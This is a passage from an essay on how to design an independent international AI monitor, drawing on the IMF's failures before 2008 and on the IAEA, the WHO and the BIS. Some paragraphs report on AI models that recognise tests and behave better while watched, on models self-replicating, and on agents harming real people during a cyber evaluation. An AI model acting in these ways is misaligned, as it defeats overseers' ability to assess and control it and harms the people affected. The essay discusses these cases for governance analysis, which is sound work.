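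The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and called the selection "non-transparent" (AP, 2026).

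The objection about authority does not fit this panel very well, because the panel cannot regulate anything and its reports may not prescribe policy. The complaint about selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General then proposed a single list for governments to accept or reject. Ukraine separately complained that the Russian member on the list had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

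The panel had not yet published anything when the United States opposed it, so its candour could not have caused the opposition. All the objections would have applied equally to a timid panel.

Being soft on one power can even give another a reason to leave. In his order on the WHO, Trump complained, among other things, that it had failed to show independence from its members' political influence, and he had long accused it of deferring to China. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly demanded that the IMF do more analysis of how non-market policies and exchange rates cause global imbalances, a subject on which its staff had criticised China that year. The IMF "must exercise its voice on this critical issue or risk being sidelined", he said, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Six months earlier he had criticised the IMF's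 gloomy forecast for the world economy, as The National (2026) reported.

Great powers seem to like candour about their rivals and dislike it about themselves. Before 2008 the IMF had one dominant member to please, but an AI monitor that covers both the United States and China can't please one by going easy on the other. If it goes easy on both, each has less reason to stay, because each would join mainly to learn about the other. The monitor may therefore have more reason to be candid than the IMF did, although two powers that both dislike scrutiny could also agree to keep it weak.

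Softening a warning about a member makes sense only if the added chance that a candid warning would drive the member out, multiplied by the value of its membership, exceeds the harm done by softening. For a body that only monitors, membership is valuable mainly because it improves the warnings, so if the leaders soften every warning about a member, little of that value is left to protect. They might soften one warning to keep their access for a more important one later, but the same reasoning will then apply to that one.

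The IMF had much more to lose, because it lends as well as monitors. The United States has committed about 112 billion dollars to it through its quota and another 76 billion through a supplementary fund. An American departure would have weakened the IMF's lending everywhere, whatever happened to its reports. An AI monitor that also ran a fund for computing power in poor countries would be in the same position. Founders can weaken the dilemma by giving the monitor no other job, but poorer states would then have less reason to join. At the vote in February, China's delegate asked the UN AI panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI expertise, as a "core issue".

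A body without the leading powers can still issue warnings. The UN panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, five months after the United States voted against appointing its members. Other governments can act on such warnings, for instance by refusing to buy a model. But they can't order a company in California or Hangzhou to hold a model back, so the host government's absence matters most when nothing short of that would help. The other states would also face pressure, since many of them depend on the United States or China for AI models, trade or military protection, and either power could complain to their governments instead of to the monitor.

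### Everyone, a few or the rest

Universal membership, as at the UN, includes countries that have not built AI but might suffer from an accident. The body's warnings are also hard to dismiss as one bloc's propaganda. But every government brings its own priorities and can object to particular experts. If members also had to approve the text of a warning, the country it was about could obstruct it. A universal body can therefore give candid warnings only if governments have no say in its findings.

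A small club of the states that build frontier AI would have the best access to evidence and could act quickly. But in a club of six, the United States and China would make up a third of the members, and nearly all of the monitoring would concern them. Countries outside would learn of a danger only if the club chose to tell them, so its warnings could easily fail to inform those at risk. The American delegate at the UN offered a different kind of club, one of "like-minded nations". It would presumably leave out China, and its monitor would have a strong incentive to judge China more harshly than the United States.

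An international body that outsiders associate with one power can lose the participation of other members. In 2023 the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's communications director, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada then suspended its participation indefinitely.

The third choice, a body of the other states, has a possible core of founders. In September 2026, a group of leaders asked UN members to explore a new international institution for frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By 22 September, the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 21 countries had backed the call. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), though it stayed open for others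 to endorse. In November, six countries signed the Paris Call, which lists the leaders' call among the efforts it builds on. Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

These states could start a monitor using whatever they can learn from released models and willing companies, and leave both powers free to join later. The founders could then settle the rules on findings before the members with the most to fear from those findings had a vote. The risk is that neither power ever joins, or that each demands changes to the rules as a condition of joining. This approach is probably still better than starting with both powers and hoping to gain independence afterwards, because members rarely give up a veto. The United States has let its share of IMF votes fall over the years to make room for new members, but it has been careful to keep enough for a veto.

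Votes need not follow economic size. If an AI body copied the IMF and weighted votes by each country's share of the industry, the United States and China would probably both get a veto. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites calculations showing that the IMF's 85 percent threshold also severely limits its ability to decide anything. The same work found that American voting power, meaning how often the country's vote changes the result, exceeds its nominal share of votes but falls steeply as the threshold rises. At 85 percent, other groups of members can block decisions too, so the United States can stop a proposal more easily than it can pass one. A monitor could avoid most of these problems by giving each member one vote on budgets and rules and no vote on findings, though large contributors might then refuse to pay.

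### Where the money comes from

UN members must pay assessed contributions, but this obligation is weakly enforced. A state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the preceding two full years. A large contributor can therefore withhold more than a year's dues without penalty, and a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto even after losing its Assembly vote.

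Voluntary contributions are easier to obtain at first, but donors can also stop them more easily. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN AI panel depends on the UN's existing resources and on gifts from states, companies and foundations. Contributions must be public, so outsiders can see when an AI company is helping to pay for an assessment of its own industry. Disclosure does not help the panel, however, if the company stops paying after an unwelcome report.

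The IMF pays most of its running costs from fees and charges on its loans, so Congress can't cut its annual budget as it can cut a payment to the UN. Yet IMF staff still censored themselves, so a secure income is not enough to ensure candor. An AI body might earn money by charging companies for tests, but the companies it judges would then be its customers. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings were far too generous.

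An endowment is the most secure source of funding and the most expensive. If a monitor costs $50 million a year and can safely spend 4 percent of its capital annually, it needs $1.25 billion before it opens. Once donors have paid, no government can threaten to withhold the money. But members also lose their easiest way to discipline a monitor that does poor work, so they would need the power to replace its leaders.

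A cheaper arrangement would combine assessed dues with a limit on each member's share and a large reserve. Suppose no member pays more than 20 percent of the same 50 million dollars, and the monitor holds 100 million in reserve. If its largest contributor left, the reserve could replace the lost 10 million a year for ten years, even without interest. Middle-sized countries would be asked to pay more because of the limit, and they may resent this if the richest members could easily afford it. Still, the monitor could more easily write a harsh report about its largest contributor if it could survive without that member's dues.

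### Choosing the people

The body can be made up of government representatives or of experts chosen to serve in a personal capacity. Representatives can help persuade their governments to act on a warning, but they can hardly sign a criticism of their own country. They suit a governing board better than a team that writes findings.

The UN AI panel consists of 40 experts. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria, considers nominations from governments and recommends the members, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees are ineligible. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Two members are American and two are Chinese, so experts from the two leading AI powers hold a tenth of the seats. The American members took their places even though their government had voted against the list,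 which shows that a government's opposition does not necessarily deprive the panel of that country's expertise.

The procedure gives the leading powers influence at an earlier stage. The Secretary-General proposes the list, and the United States and China can each veto a candidate for Secretary-General in the Security Council. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that António Guterres, who championed the panel, is stepping down after a decade. The next list will come from a successor whom neither power vetoed. An independent search committee could propose the names instead, but someone would have to appoint the committee. If members were drawn by lot from candidates who meet a published standard, they would not owe their seats to anyone, but the panel might have no one who understands biological weapons, for example.

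Terms of office matter as much as the first appointment. The panel's members serve for three years, until February 2029, and the resolution does not say whether they may serve again. Members who hope for a second term have a reason to be careful about criticizing governments. The General Assembly may also reconsider the whole panel in its session that begins in September 2027, before the first terms end. An early review is a reasonable precaution with an untested institution, but the panel will be writing its first full reports while governments are deciding whether to keep it.

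Limiting leaders to a single term means they don't need to please whoever would reappoint them. Proposals for other independent offices often suggest eight years, but that may be too long for AI, where someone's technical knowledge can go out of date in two or three. A single five-year term looks like a better compromise, with terms ending in different years so that no government can help replace the whole panel at once. Member governments would have to keep a poor choice until the term ended, unless they kept a narrow power to dismiss for misconduct. A leader could also still hope to become a minister at home afterwards. Banning former leaders from government and industry jobs for some years would deal with that, but many of the best candidates would then refuse the post.

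## Getting the evidence from members who know more

Even with secure funding and an independent leader, a monitor usually knows less than its members about what is happening inside them. This information asymmetry, as economists call it, can keep a monitor quiet in two ways. The monitor may lack a fact it needs, such as how much a bank would lose if house prices fell by a fifth. Or it may know enough to be worried but say nothing, because it assumes that a member with better data would have noticed a real danger. More access solves the first problem but does little for the second, because the member will nearly always still have more data than the monitor.

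### What the IMF could already see

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that missing data was a problem but not a core reason for the IMF's failure before 2008. Staff had ignored or misread available figures on credit growth, banks' borrowing, the spread of risky instruments and household debt. Much of this data was public. Subprime loans and the slightly safer Alt-A loans rose from 9 percent of new American mortgages in 2002 to nearly 34 percent in 2006, according to Dhar's paper for the evaluation office. Mortgage debt more than doubled between 1999 and 2007, to 10.5 trillion dollars. The Federal Bureau of Investigation warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud as early as 2004.

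The evaluators also pointed out that IMF staff had no additional access to data when they finally estimated the losses at up to 1 trillion dollars, in April 2008. This comparison is a little unfair, because by then defaults and falling prices had produced figures that nobody could have had in 2006. But it shows that the IMF could make a frightening estimate about its largest member from the outside.

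The IMF had less data on some emerging economies but warned about them anyway. Where it lacked data on rich countries, it still praised their financial systems and the way securitisation spread risk. If staff had really thought they knew too little to judge American banks, they would have been as reluctant to call them sound as to call them weak.

IMF staff thought the evaluators had dismissed missing data too quickly, and they had a point about the size and location of the losses. In 2006 nobody could say who would ultimately bear the losses on American mortgages. Without data on the banks' holdings, IMF staff couldn't have named the banks in most danger or worked out how much each might lose. But even without that data, they could have told members that nobody knew where the losses would fall, which was itself alarming.

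### Deferring to the better informed

Distrust of their own judgement did more to keep staff quiet. They believed that American, British and euro-area officials based their confidence on information about individual banks, which the IMF did not have and could not have analysed in depth anyway, the Independent Evaluation Office found. Some staff doubted that they could add anything to the work of the Federal Reserve, with its much larger body of economists, and thought that challenging its analysis would take more effort than they could afford. Management reasoned in a similar way. It had few experienced financial specialists and preferred to send them where their advice was likelier to change policy. That left the reviews of the United States to people who had even more reason to defer. (Respect of this kind can grow into intellectual capture.)

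The officials knew less than the staff supposed. In September 2005 an association of American mortgage insurers wrote to the Federal Reserve about risky lending and said that banks were not admitting to the Fed that they had lowered their standards. The IMF was relying on the Fed to be better informed, but some of the Fed's information came from banks with a reason to hide the problem.

A monitor can still reasonably give some weight to a better-informed member's reassurance, but how much depends on what the member would have said if things had been bad. Suppose a monitor puts the chance that a country's banks are seriously weak at 20 percent, and officials would call sound banks sound 95 percent of the time. If they would also call weak banks sound 80 percent of the time, out of pride or fear of a panic, their reassurance should lower the monitor's estimate only to about 17 percent. If they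 would call weak banks sound just 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall below 3 percent. IMF staff treated American confidence as if it were the second, stronger kind of evidence. They had little basis for doing so, because governments rarely announce that their own banks are in trouble.

A manager can find out fairly easily whether a team is short of data or is deferring, by asking what figure it is missing and what it would conclude if that figure turned out high or low. Analysts who are short of data can answer, but those who are deferring usually can't. The IMF's evaluators suspected that the teams on advanced economies couldn't have answered.

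### The assessment that came too late

The IMF could examine a financial system in depth through the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which it and the World Bank set up in 1999 after the Asian crisis. A specialist team stress-tests a country's financial system, measures its regulation against international standards and reviews its crisis arrangements. Participation was voluntary. By mid-2009 more than two-thirds of members had taken part, but the United States, China and Indonesia were notable exceptions, according to the IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009). Between 2004 and 2007, IMF staff repeatedly asked the United States to take part, but it did not agree.

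The United States had agreed in principle to an assessment by November 2008, when G20 leaders promised that all their countries would undergo one. IMF teams visited in autumn 2009 and early 2010, and the IMF published the results in July 2010, three years after the crisis began. The United States was the last G7 country to take part.

In the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Briefing* (2010), the team's leader, Christopher Towe, praised the Americans highly for the access they gave to people, from the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve down. But the team had to work with publicly available data, because the regulators did not feel they had the authority to hand over figures on individual banks. Towe didn't think this had done much harm, because American banks publish a great deal. His team estimated that banks in the United States needed another 41 billion dollars of capital,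 or close to 80 billion in a bad scenario. It published these results by group of banks, without naming individual banks.

When the IMF finally carried out a full assessment of the United States, its most powerful member, it received no secret data. The earlier American refusal had mostly kept the IMF from devoting more experts and attention to the country's financial system. The IMF's *United States Financial System Stability Assessment* (2010) lists a team of at least 17, with specialists in many parts of finance. Before the crisis, the financial experts on the annual reviews had been relatively junior, and some were learning about American markets on the job. An assessment also commits the IMF to answering set questions about a country's regulators, whether or not anyone is worried about those regulators.

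Towe's team thought the American system had too many regulators and would have preferred Congress to merge some of them. Because of the delay, the team published this view days after the main reform bill had become law, too late to influence it.

It is harder to say what an assessment of the United States in 2005 or 2006 would have achieved. The evaluators called its absence regrettable and thought it might have detected some of the weaknesses, but they noted that the same programme had produced overly positive reports on other rich countries. The IMF later doubted that its usual approach would have found the subprime problem. Larry Promisel, a consultant who reviewed the programme for the IMF and World Bank, found that assessors rarely took full account of events in other countries and sometimes blurred their message by balancing each criticism with praise. An assessment in 2006 would most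 likely have had a reassuring headline, but it would at least have given other governments some useful detail. In September 2010 the IMF's Executive Board made the stability part of the assessment compulsory for the 25 largest financial sectors.

### Inspections by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has far stronger powers over most states than the IMF does. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no such duty. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer", under which it lists civilian facilities that the agency may inspect. The agency picks a few, and the state can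 remove a facility from the list.

The rationale for the arrangement is that inspectors are looking for states that are secretly making bombs, and these five already have them. The United States made its offer largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

That rationale doesn't carry over to AI, because the most dangerous systems will probably be in the states that would be making the offers. A monitor that worked by invitation would see released models and perhaps some civilian research, but not a model that a government had reserved for its own cyber operations. This limit matters for proposals for an "IAEA for AI", because the powers people have in mind are the ones the agency uses on its weaker members.

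The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different difficulty in January 2020, when it needed new facts every day from one member, China. On 31 December 2019 its staff found public reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and the next day asked China to verify them. China replied on 3 January. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alerts, the WHO could ask for information but could not compel China to provide it, and it could not send investigators without an invitation.

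In June 2020 the Associated Press reported that WHO officials had praised China's openness in public while complaining privately about how little information it was giving them. The report drew on recordings of internal meetings held that January. The AP also reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the coronavirus's genome more than a week before China released it. China maintained that it had shared information promptly. The WHO's officials apparently feared that they would lose what access they had if they criticized China. They may have been right, but other governments heard the praise and had no way of knowing about the complaints.

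Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led an independent panel that reviewed the episode for the WHO's members and reported in May 2021. The panel thought the WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January, about a week before it did. It also thought the WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus was spreading between people, even though no one had confirmed it yet. But the panel put much of the blame on the regulations, which it said held back rapid action. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish what it knew about an outbreak without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice.

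The panel also faulted governments, many of which did little in February 2020, after the WHO had declared the emergency. But missing data clearly did harm in the early weeks, and the WHO could have reduced that harm by saying what data it lacked.

### Whether missing data matters more in AI

Outsiders could see the danger in American housing because banks publish accounts, officials keep public records of house sales, and traders put prices on securities. Outsiders can examine released AI models even more closely than they could a bank's loan book in 2006, so the IMF evaluators' finding probably holds for those models too. A monitor that stays silent about them can't easily blame a lack of data.

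When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders depend on the company to reveal what it can do. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. Outsiders could judge the model's mathematical ability only because OpenAI chose to publish the results. A company has less reason to publish what such a model can do to a power grid. Bello also cites a warning by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others that when companies have systems that automate AI research, they will use them in-house first, possibly without anyone outside noticing.

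The host government may not know either. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. China's draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version, in 2023, exempted them. A cooperative government might therefore have no legal right to the information a monitor asks it for. This is a bigger problem than the one facing the American bank regulators who talked to Towe, who had the figures but couldn't share them.

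Companies and governments also have legitimate reasons to keep secrets from an international monitor, including the risk of leaks. A training method can be worth billions of dollars, and information that helps an expert judge whether a model could write a cyberweapon might also help someone write one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them found that when the United States considered sharing nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, complex technologies required more trust than simple ones, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Another described how Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project.

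Even full access can leave a monitor with contradictory evidence. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba could copy themselves without human help, which many researchers treat as a red line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Both teams had full access, since anyone could download the models. A monitor that receives two such results and has no testers of its own will be tempted to believe the one its powerful member prefers, or to call the matter unsettled and say nothing. It would do better to have each team run the other's tests and to publish where the results differ.

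Some tests are also becoming too easy to be informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16. OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound". These limits affect the companies as much as the monitor. A company knows far more than the monitor about how it built a model and how its staff use it, but it may not know much more about what a determined attacker could do with the model. The monitor should therefore defer to the company more on the facts it reports than on the conclusions it draws about what its model could do.

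Finally, many recent models can often detect when someone is testing them, and may behave better during the test than they would elsewhere. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure does not solve this problem. He contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, and a court could order the owner to reveal it. But according to Rost, even an overseer with full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs cannot tell from them how the model will behave when it isn't being tested.

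Rost is right that publishing more documents won't fix a misleading test, but he may be too pessimistic about access. A model can distort a test it recognises much more easily than it can distort records of its ordinary use inside the company, and a monitoring body can get those records only through access. Rost also acknowledges that he compared only six arrangements, rated them by himself, and can't tell whether oversight is weak at the frontier because the models are capable or because the institutions are poorly designed.

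Missing data is thus a bigger obstacle for an AI monitor than it was for the IMF, at least with unreleased models. Deference to the companies could well be a bigger obstacle too, because they employ so many of the people who understand the systems.

### Ways to get the evidence

A right of access written into the body's treaty would be the most powerful remedy, if members accepted it. IMF members must supply economic data, but the same treaty lets them withhold detail that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. That exception is modest for economic statistics, but nearly all the evidence about AI concerns the affairs of a few corporations, so a body that borrowed the IMF's clause would have a right to almost none of it. The treaty would have to cover company data expressly and oblige each member to pass a law that lets the monitor obtain it. It should also cover models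 that companies use only internally, or companies could avoid scrutiny by delaying a release.

The leading AI powers are the states least likely to sign a treaty giving the monitor a right of access, and a state that signs can still stall. The monitor would therefore be unwise to rely on that right alone. In the meantime, smaller members can make access for the monitor a condition of buying a company's models or letting it build data centres.

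A monitor with its own testers doesn't have to take a company's results on trust, and its staff learn enough to disagree with the company's experts. This is the only proposed remedy that directly addresses deference. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to improve their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This cooperation gives testers early access, but it also lets a company punish an unwelcome finding by delaying access to its next model.

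Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. It had resumed most of the work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The national cyber security agency helped it, but an international body would not automatically have such help. A similar accident at an international body would give any reluctant member a strong reason to refuse to share its models, so the body should probably start with less dangerous tests and leave some of the more dangerous ones to national institutes, with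 its own observers present.

Incident reports are less burdensome and carry less risk. If a company must report serious accidents within days, and the duty covers internal use, it has to reveal something about its internal models whenever one goes seriously wrong. But the reports come after the harm, or at best after a near miss, and a year without reports may mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported what did. The institute's report was voluntary and did it no obvious good, and companies can't be counted on to be so forthcoming about incidents that outsiders would otherwise never hear of. The monitor can check the reports against what hospitals, banks and security firms notice.

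Employees are the only source with access to an unreleased model who could give the monitor evidence without the consent of the model's owner or the host government. An engineer who knows that her company has concealed a dangerous capability could tell the monitor, if the law protected her from dismissal and prosecution. The monitor can promise to keep her name secret, but only her own country can give her that legal protection, and it's unlikely to do so where state secrets are involved. An employee can also be mistaken or resentful. The evaluators who studied the IMF discarded accounts they couldn't confirm. A monitor looking for rare disasters should be slower to discard such accounts, and should use them to ask the company specific questions.

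The monitor would also hear more from employees about American companies than Chinese ones, because an American engineer takes a smaller risk in talking to an international body. Public data has the same drawback. Towe could do without confidential figures because the American system is so transparent. A monitor that relied on public data would therefore be hardest on the most open members.

Knowledge of computing capacity is more evenly shared, because large data centres are difficult to hide. They need land, electricity and chips, and outsiders can estimate their size from satellite images and purchases. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Bello points out that this threshold measures computing power, not what a model can do.

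A monitor can learn little from computing capacity. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 800 years to complete 10²⁵ operations, while a data centre with 100,000 of them would need about three days. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre spent those three days training a new model or answering customers' questions. A monitor can use computing capacity to decide which companies to ask about and to estimate roughly how far behind the leaders a secretive one could be, but not to support a warning about a particular danger.

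### Publishing what was refused

All of these remedies except the last can fail if someone refuses. The monitor can still report the refusal without anyone's cooperation.

The IAEA has given a candid warning about a weak member that withheld evidence. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. They asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board told the UN Security Council that it could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The agency couldn't prove that North Korea was building a bomb, and North Korea went on to build several. But more than 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, every government on the Council knew what it had refused to show the inspectors.

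The IMF could have opened each review of the United States from 2004 to 2007 with a sentence saying that its largest member had again declined an assessment of its financial sector. In January 2020 the WHO could have listed the questions it had asked China and the dates it got answers. Both could have made these statements without the information the members were withholding.

To be useful, a statement of this kind must include what the monitor asked for and when, the reason the member or company gave for refusing, and how the gap affects the risk estimate. The last part is the most important. Most readers will skip "We did not have access to the company's internal models" because it reads like a technical note. A better version would be: "The company refused us access to its strongest internal model on 20 March. Its released model took over the test network in three of ten attempts. We have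 not seen the stronger model, but we assume it would do so at least as often."

Members may prefer an embarrassing refusal to share evidence over a damaging finding, so the monitor shouldn't let a refusal improve anyone's rating. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if buyers in a market assume the worst about silent sellers, the sellers with the best goods will disclose their quality, then the next best will, until only the worst have nothing to gain by disclosing. In principle, a monitor that assumed the worst about undisclosed systems could draw out evidence in the same way.

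The result depends on sellers being able to prove their quality without giving anything up, and in AI they often can't. A company with a safe model might refuse a test because it would expose the company's methods, and a government might refuse on principle. If the monitor assumed the worst about all of them, it would raise many false alarms and readers would learn to ignore it. A more moderate rule would be to assume that an undisclosed system is about as dangerous as the most dangerous comparable one the monitor has seen, and to lower that estimate only in response to evidence. A company with a genuine secret could let a few cleared testers examine the model on its premises and take away only the results. If it refused that too, the monitor would have some evidence that its reasons are weak.

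## Analysing the evidence without sharing the members' assumptions

Two monitors can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Before 2008, IMF staff had data on American credit and household debt but mostly ignored or misread it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also tracked credit growth and saw a boom that could end very badly. The two institutions differed mainly in what they assumed about how economies work.

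### Five ways to miss a risk

The IMF's analytical failures are easy to confuse because they all led to the same reassuring reports. Anyone designing a monitor has to distinguish between them, since a remedy for one may not fix another.

The psychologist Irving Janis made the word "groupthink" famous in 1972, after studying how President Kennedy's advisers came to support a disastrous invasion of Cuba. He argued that people in a close-knit group value agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves, and each then takes the others' silence for agreement. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office applied the term to the IMF's macroeconomists, who shared the belief that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble. They also thought a crisis in a large rich country was unlikely, although Japan had suffered one in the 1990s. The office's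 Advisory Group, ten senior economists and officials who met in October 2010, said that the IMF should have examined Japan's experience more fully. The neglect of Japan is better evidence of groupthink than the staff's agreement, since people often agree because they are right.

In intellectual capture, reviewers take their mistaken assumption from the party under review. IMF staff were "sometimes in awe of" the reputation and expertise of officials in rich countries. The Advisory Group noticed that staff challenged governments more readily on budgets than on monetary policy or banking. Respect for expertise explains this difference better than fear of powerful members, which would have made staff timid about budgets too. Macroeconomists felt competent to judge a budget, but they knew that central banks had more data and specialists. The group called this a case of "complete intellectual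 capture". One of its members, William White, was not neutral, because he had run the BIS's economics department and had spent years on the losing side of this argument.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations and overlook what doesn't, can mislead an analyst who works alone. IMF staff expected trouble from American borrowing abroad and a falling dollar. The evaluators thought this expectation might explain why the staff largely ignored the evidence of other dangers. Another possible explanation is that the largest shareholders had pressed the IMF to spend more time on exchange rates.

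Even an open-minded economist would have struggled to see the danger using the IMF's favoured tools. Staff relied heavily on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which calculate how households and firms adjust after a shock. The versions they used covered money and asset markets in only the most basic way, so they could not show what would happen if banks stopped lending to each other. In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, by then the IMF's chief economist, admitted that until recently he had thought the business of banks had "relatively little importance for economic fluctuations". Stress tests also typically left out second-round effects, such as one bank's forced sales lowering the value of what other banks own, and some officials and staff believed that the tests had made people complacent.

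The last problem was that departments worked in silos. Many of the economists who covered particular countries ignored the *Global Financial Stability Report*, and comments from other departments usually arrived after authors had made up their minds. Macroeconomists also undervalued the financial experts, who had a lower status at the IMF. Better communication would have helped, because some staff had the relevant facts, but it would have done much less to change the shared belief that banks could look after themselves.

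An analyst who agrees with the government has no criticism to withhold, so most of the IMF's US team would probably have written the same reports even with jobs for life and complete independence. Some staff did disagree, including Rajan, and a majority of those who answered a survey said that their research conclusions had to be in line with the IMF's views. Protection might have freed the staff who disagreed to speak, but they would still have had to persuade colleagues who sincerely thought them wrong.

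Hiring from outside would not necessarily have helped either. Biagio Bossone, who worked on the evaluation, wrote on VoxEU that the IMF belonged to a "global groupthink", in which people moved quickly between universities, banks and governments and took the same ideas, many of them American, with them. If he is right, an economist recruited from a leading university or the Federal Reserve would have brought the same assumptions to the IMF.

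### The institution that did warn

*Independent Review of BIS Research* (Allen, Bean and De Gregorio, 2016) found that the BIS was almost the only official institution to warn about the build-up of debt before the crisis. White gave the reasoning in an April 2006 working paper, *Is price stability enough?* Most central bankers thought that keeping inflation low would keep the economy reasonably stable. White pointed out that consumer prices had been fairly steady before the American depression of the 1930s, Japan's long slump and the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. In each case, credit, investment and the prices of assets such as shares and property had risen sharply.

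White thought such cycles had become more likely since governments deregulated finance. Optimism leads banks to lend more, which raises asset prices, and the higher prices then serve as security for more lending. When the optimism proves mistaken, the process reverses, but the debts remain. Central banks cannot see this coming by watching inflation, and low inflation may even make it worse by letting them keep interest rates low. White therefore wanted them to look more than the usual two years ahead and give more weight to credit.

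In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2025), White said that for more than a decade the BIS had both published its views on excessive debt and given central bankers internal papers about it. When the trouble began in 2007, he and his colleagues were "totally unsurprised" and only wondered how bad it would be. He hadn't expected Lehman Brothers to be the bank that failed, but he compared the system to an overinflated balloon, which will burst even if nobody can say where.

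Still, the BIS would not have passed all the tests for a candid warning. The overview of its *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), published less than two months before the crisis began, said that asset markets were "priced to perfection" and that an unwelcome shock might have unexpected consequences. It named the United States and discussed its housing market, but it gave no likelihoods and said that banks were "generally in a stronger position" than at similar points in earlier cycles. A British newspaper report, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007), was more dramatic and led with the "dangerous credit bubble". The blogger who posted it predicted that the press would report the story "but not very prominently".

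The BIS's frankness is hard to credit to independence, because central banks own the BIS and White was criticising their policies. However, a BIS report on the duties of its directors says that the central bank governors on the board owe loyalty to the institution as well as to its shareholders, which may have given its economists some protection. John Q (2008), in *The unsustainable has run its course*, suggested that the BIS could also be frank because it has to worry less than a national central bank about damaging confidence or provoking politicians. The BIS also published White's paper as his own view and stated that its annual report did not necessarily reflect the views of member central banks. These arrangements made it easier to publish a warning, but they don't explain why anyone at the BIS saw the danger.

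The better explanation is that White was using a different theory. He drew on economic history and on the Austrian school, whose economists, including Friedrich Hayek, had argued between the wars that easy credit leads businesses into investments that later fail. Most economists had dropped this theory decades earlier. It gave White a reason to watch credit when inflation was low. He didn't have to be an outsider to use it, and he had spent 22 years at Canada's central bank before he joined the BIS. The IMF could have employed people who thought this way without changing its treaty or its voting rules.

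The warnings had little effect. *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009) reported that central bankers preferred to listen to Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve until 2006. But Greenspan's supporters also had evidence. *Monetary policy* (Issing, 2024) recalls the case that the economists Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis made in 2005. The collapse of technology shares after 2000 had wiped out about 8 trillion dollars, yet the recession was small and no sizeable bank failed. They concluded that central banks could let a bubble burst and "mop up" afterwards. But their argument rested mostly on a crash in shares, where the losses fell largely on people who could bear them, whereas banks had financed the housing boom with borrowed money.

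White thinks central bankers were too committed to their view of the economy to admit a mistake. He may be right, but people who lose an argument often say this about the winners. Allen and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that the BIS might have persuaded more economists if it had put more of its research through peer review. A central bank that followed the BIS's advice would also have had to accept slower growth for years to avoid a crisis that might not come, and the BIS, which had been worried since the 1990s, could not say when to start.

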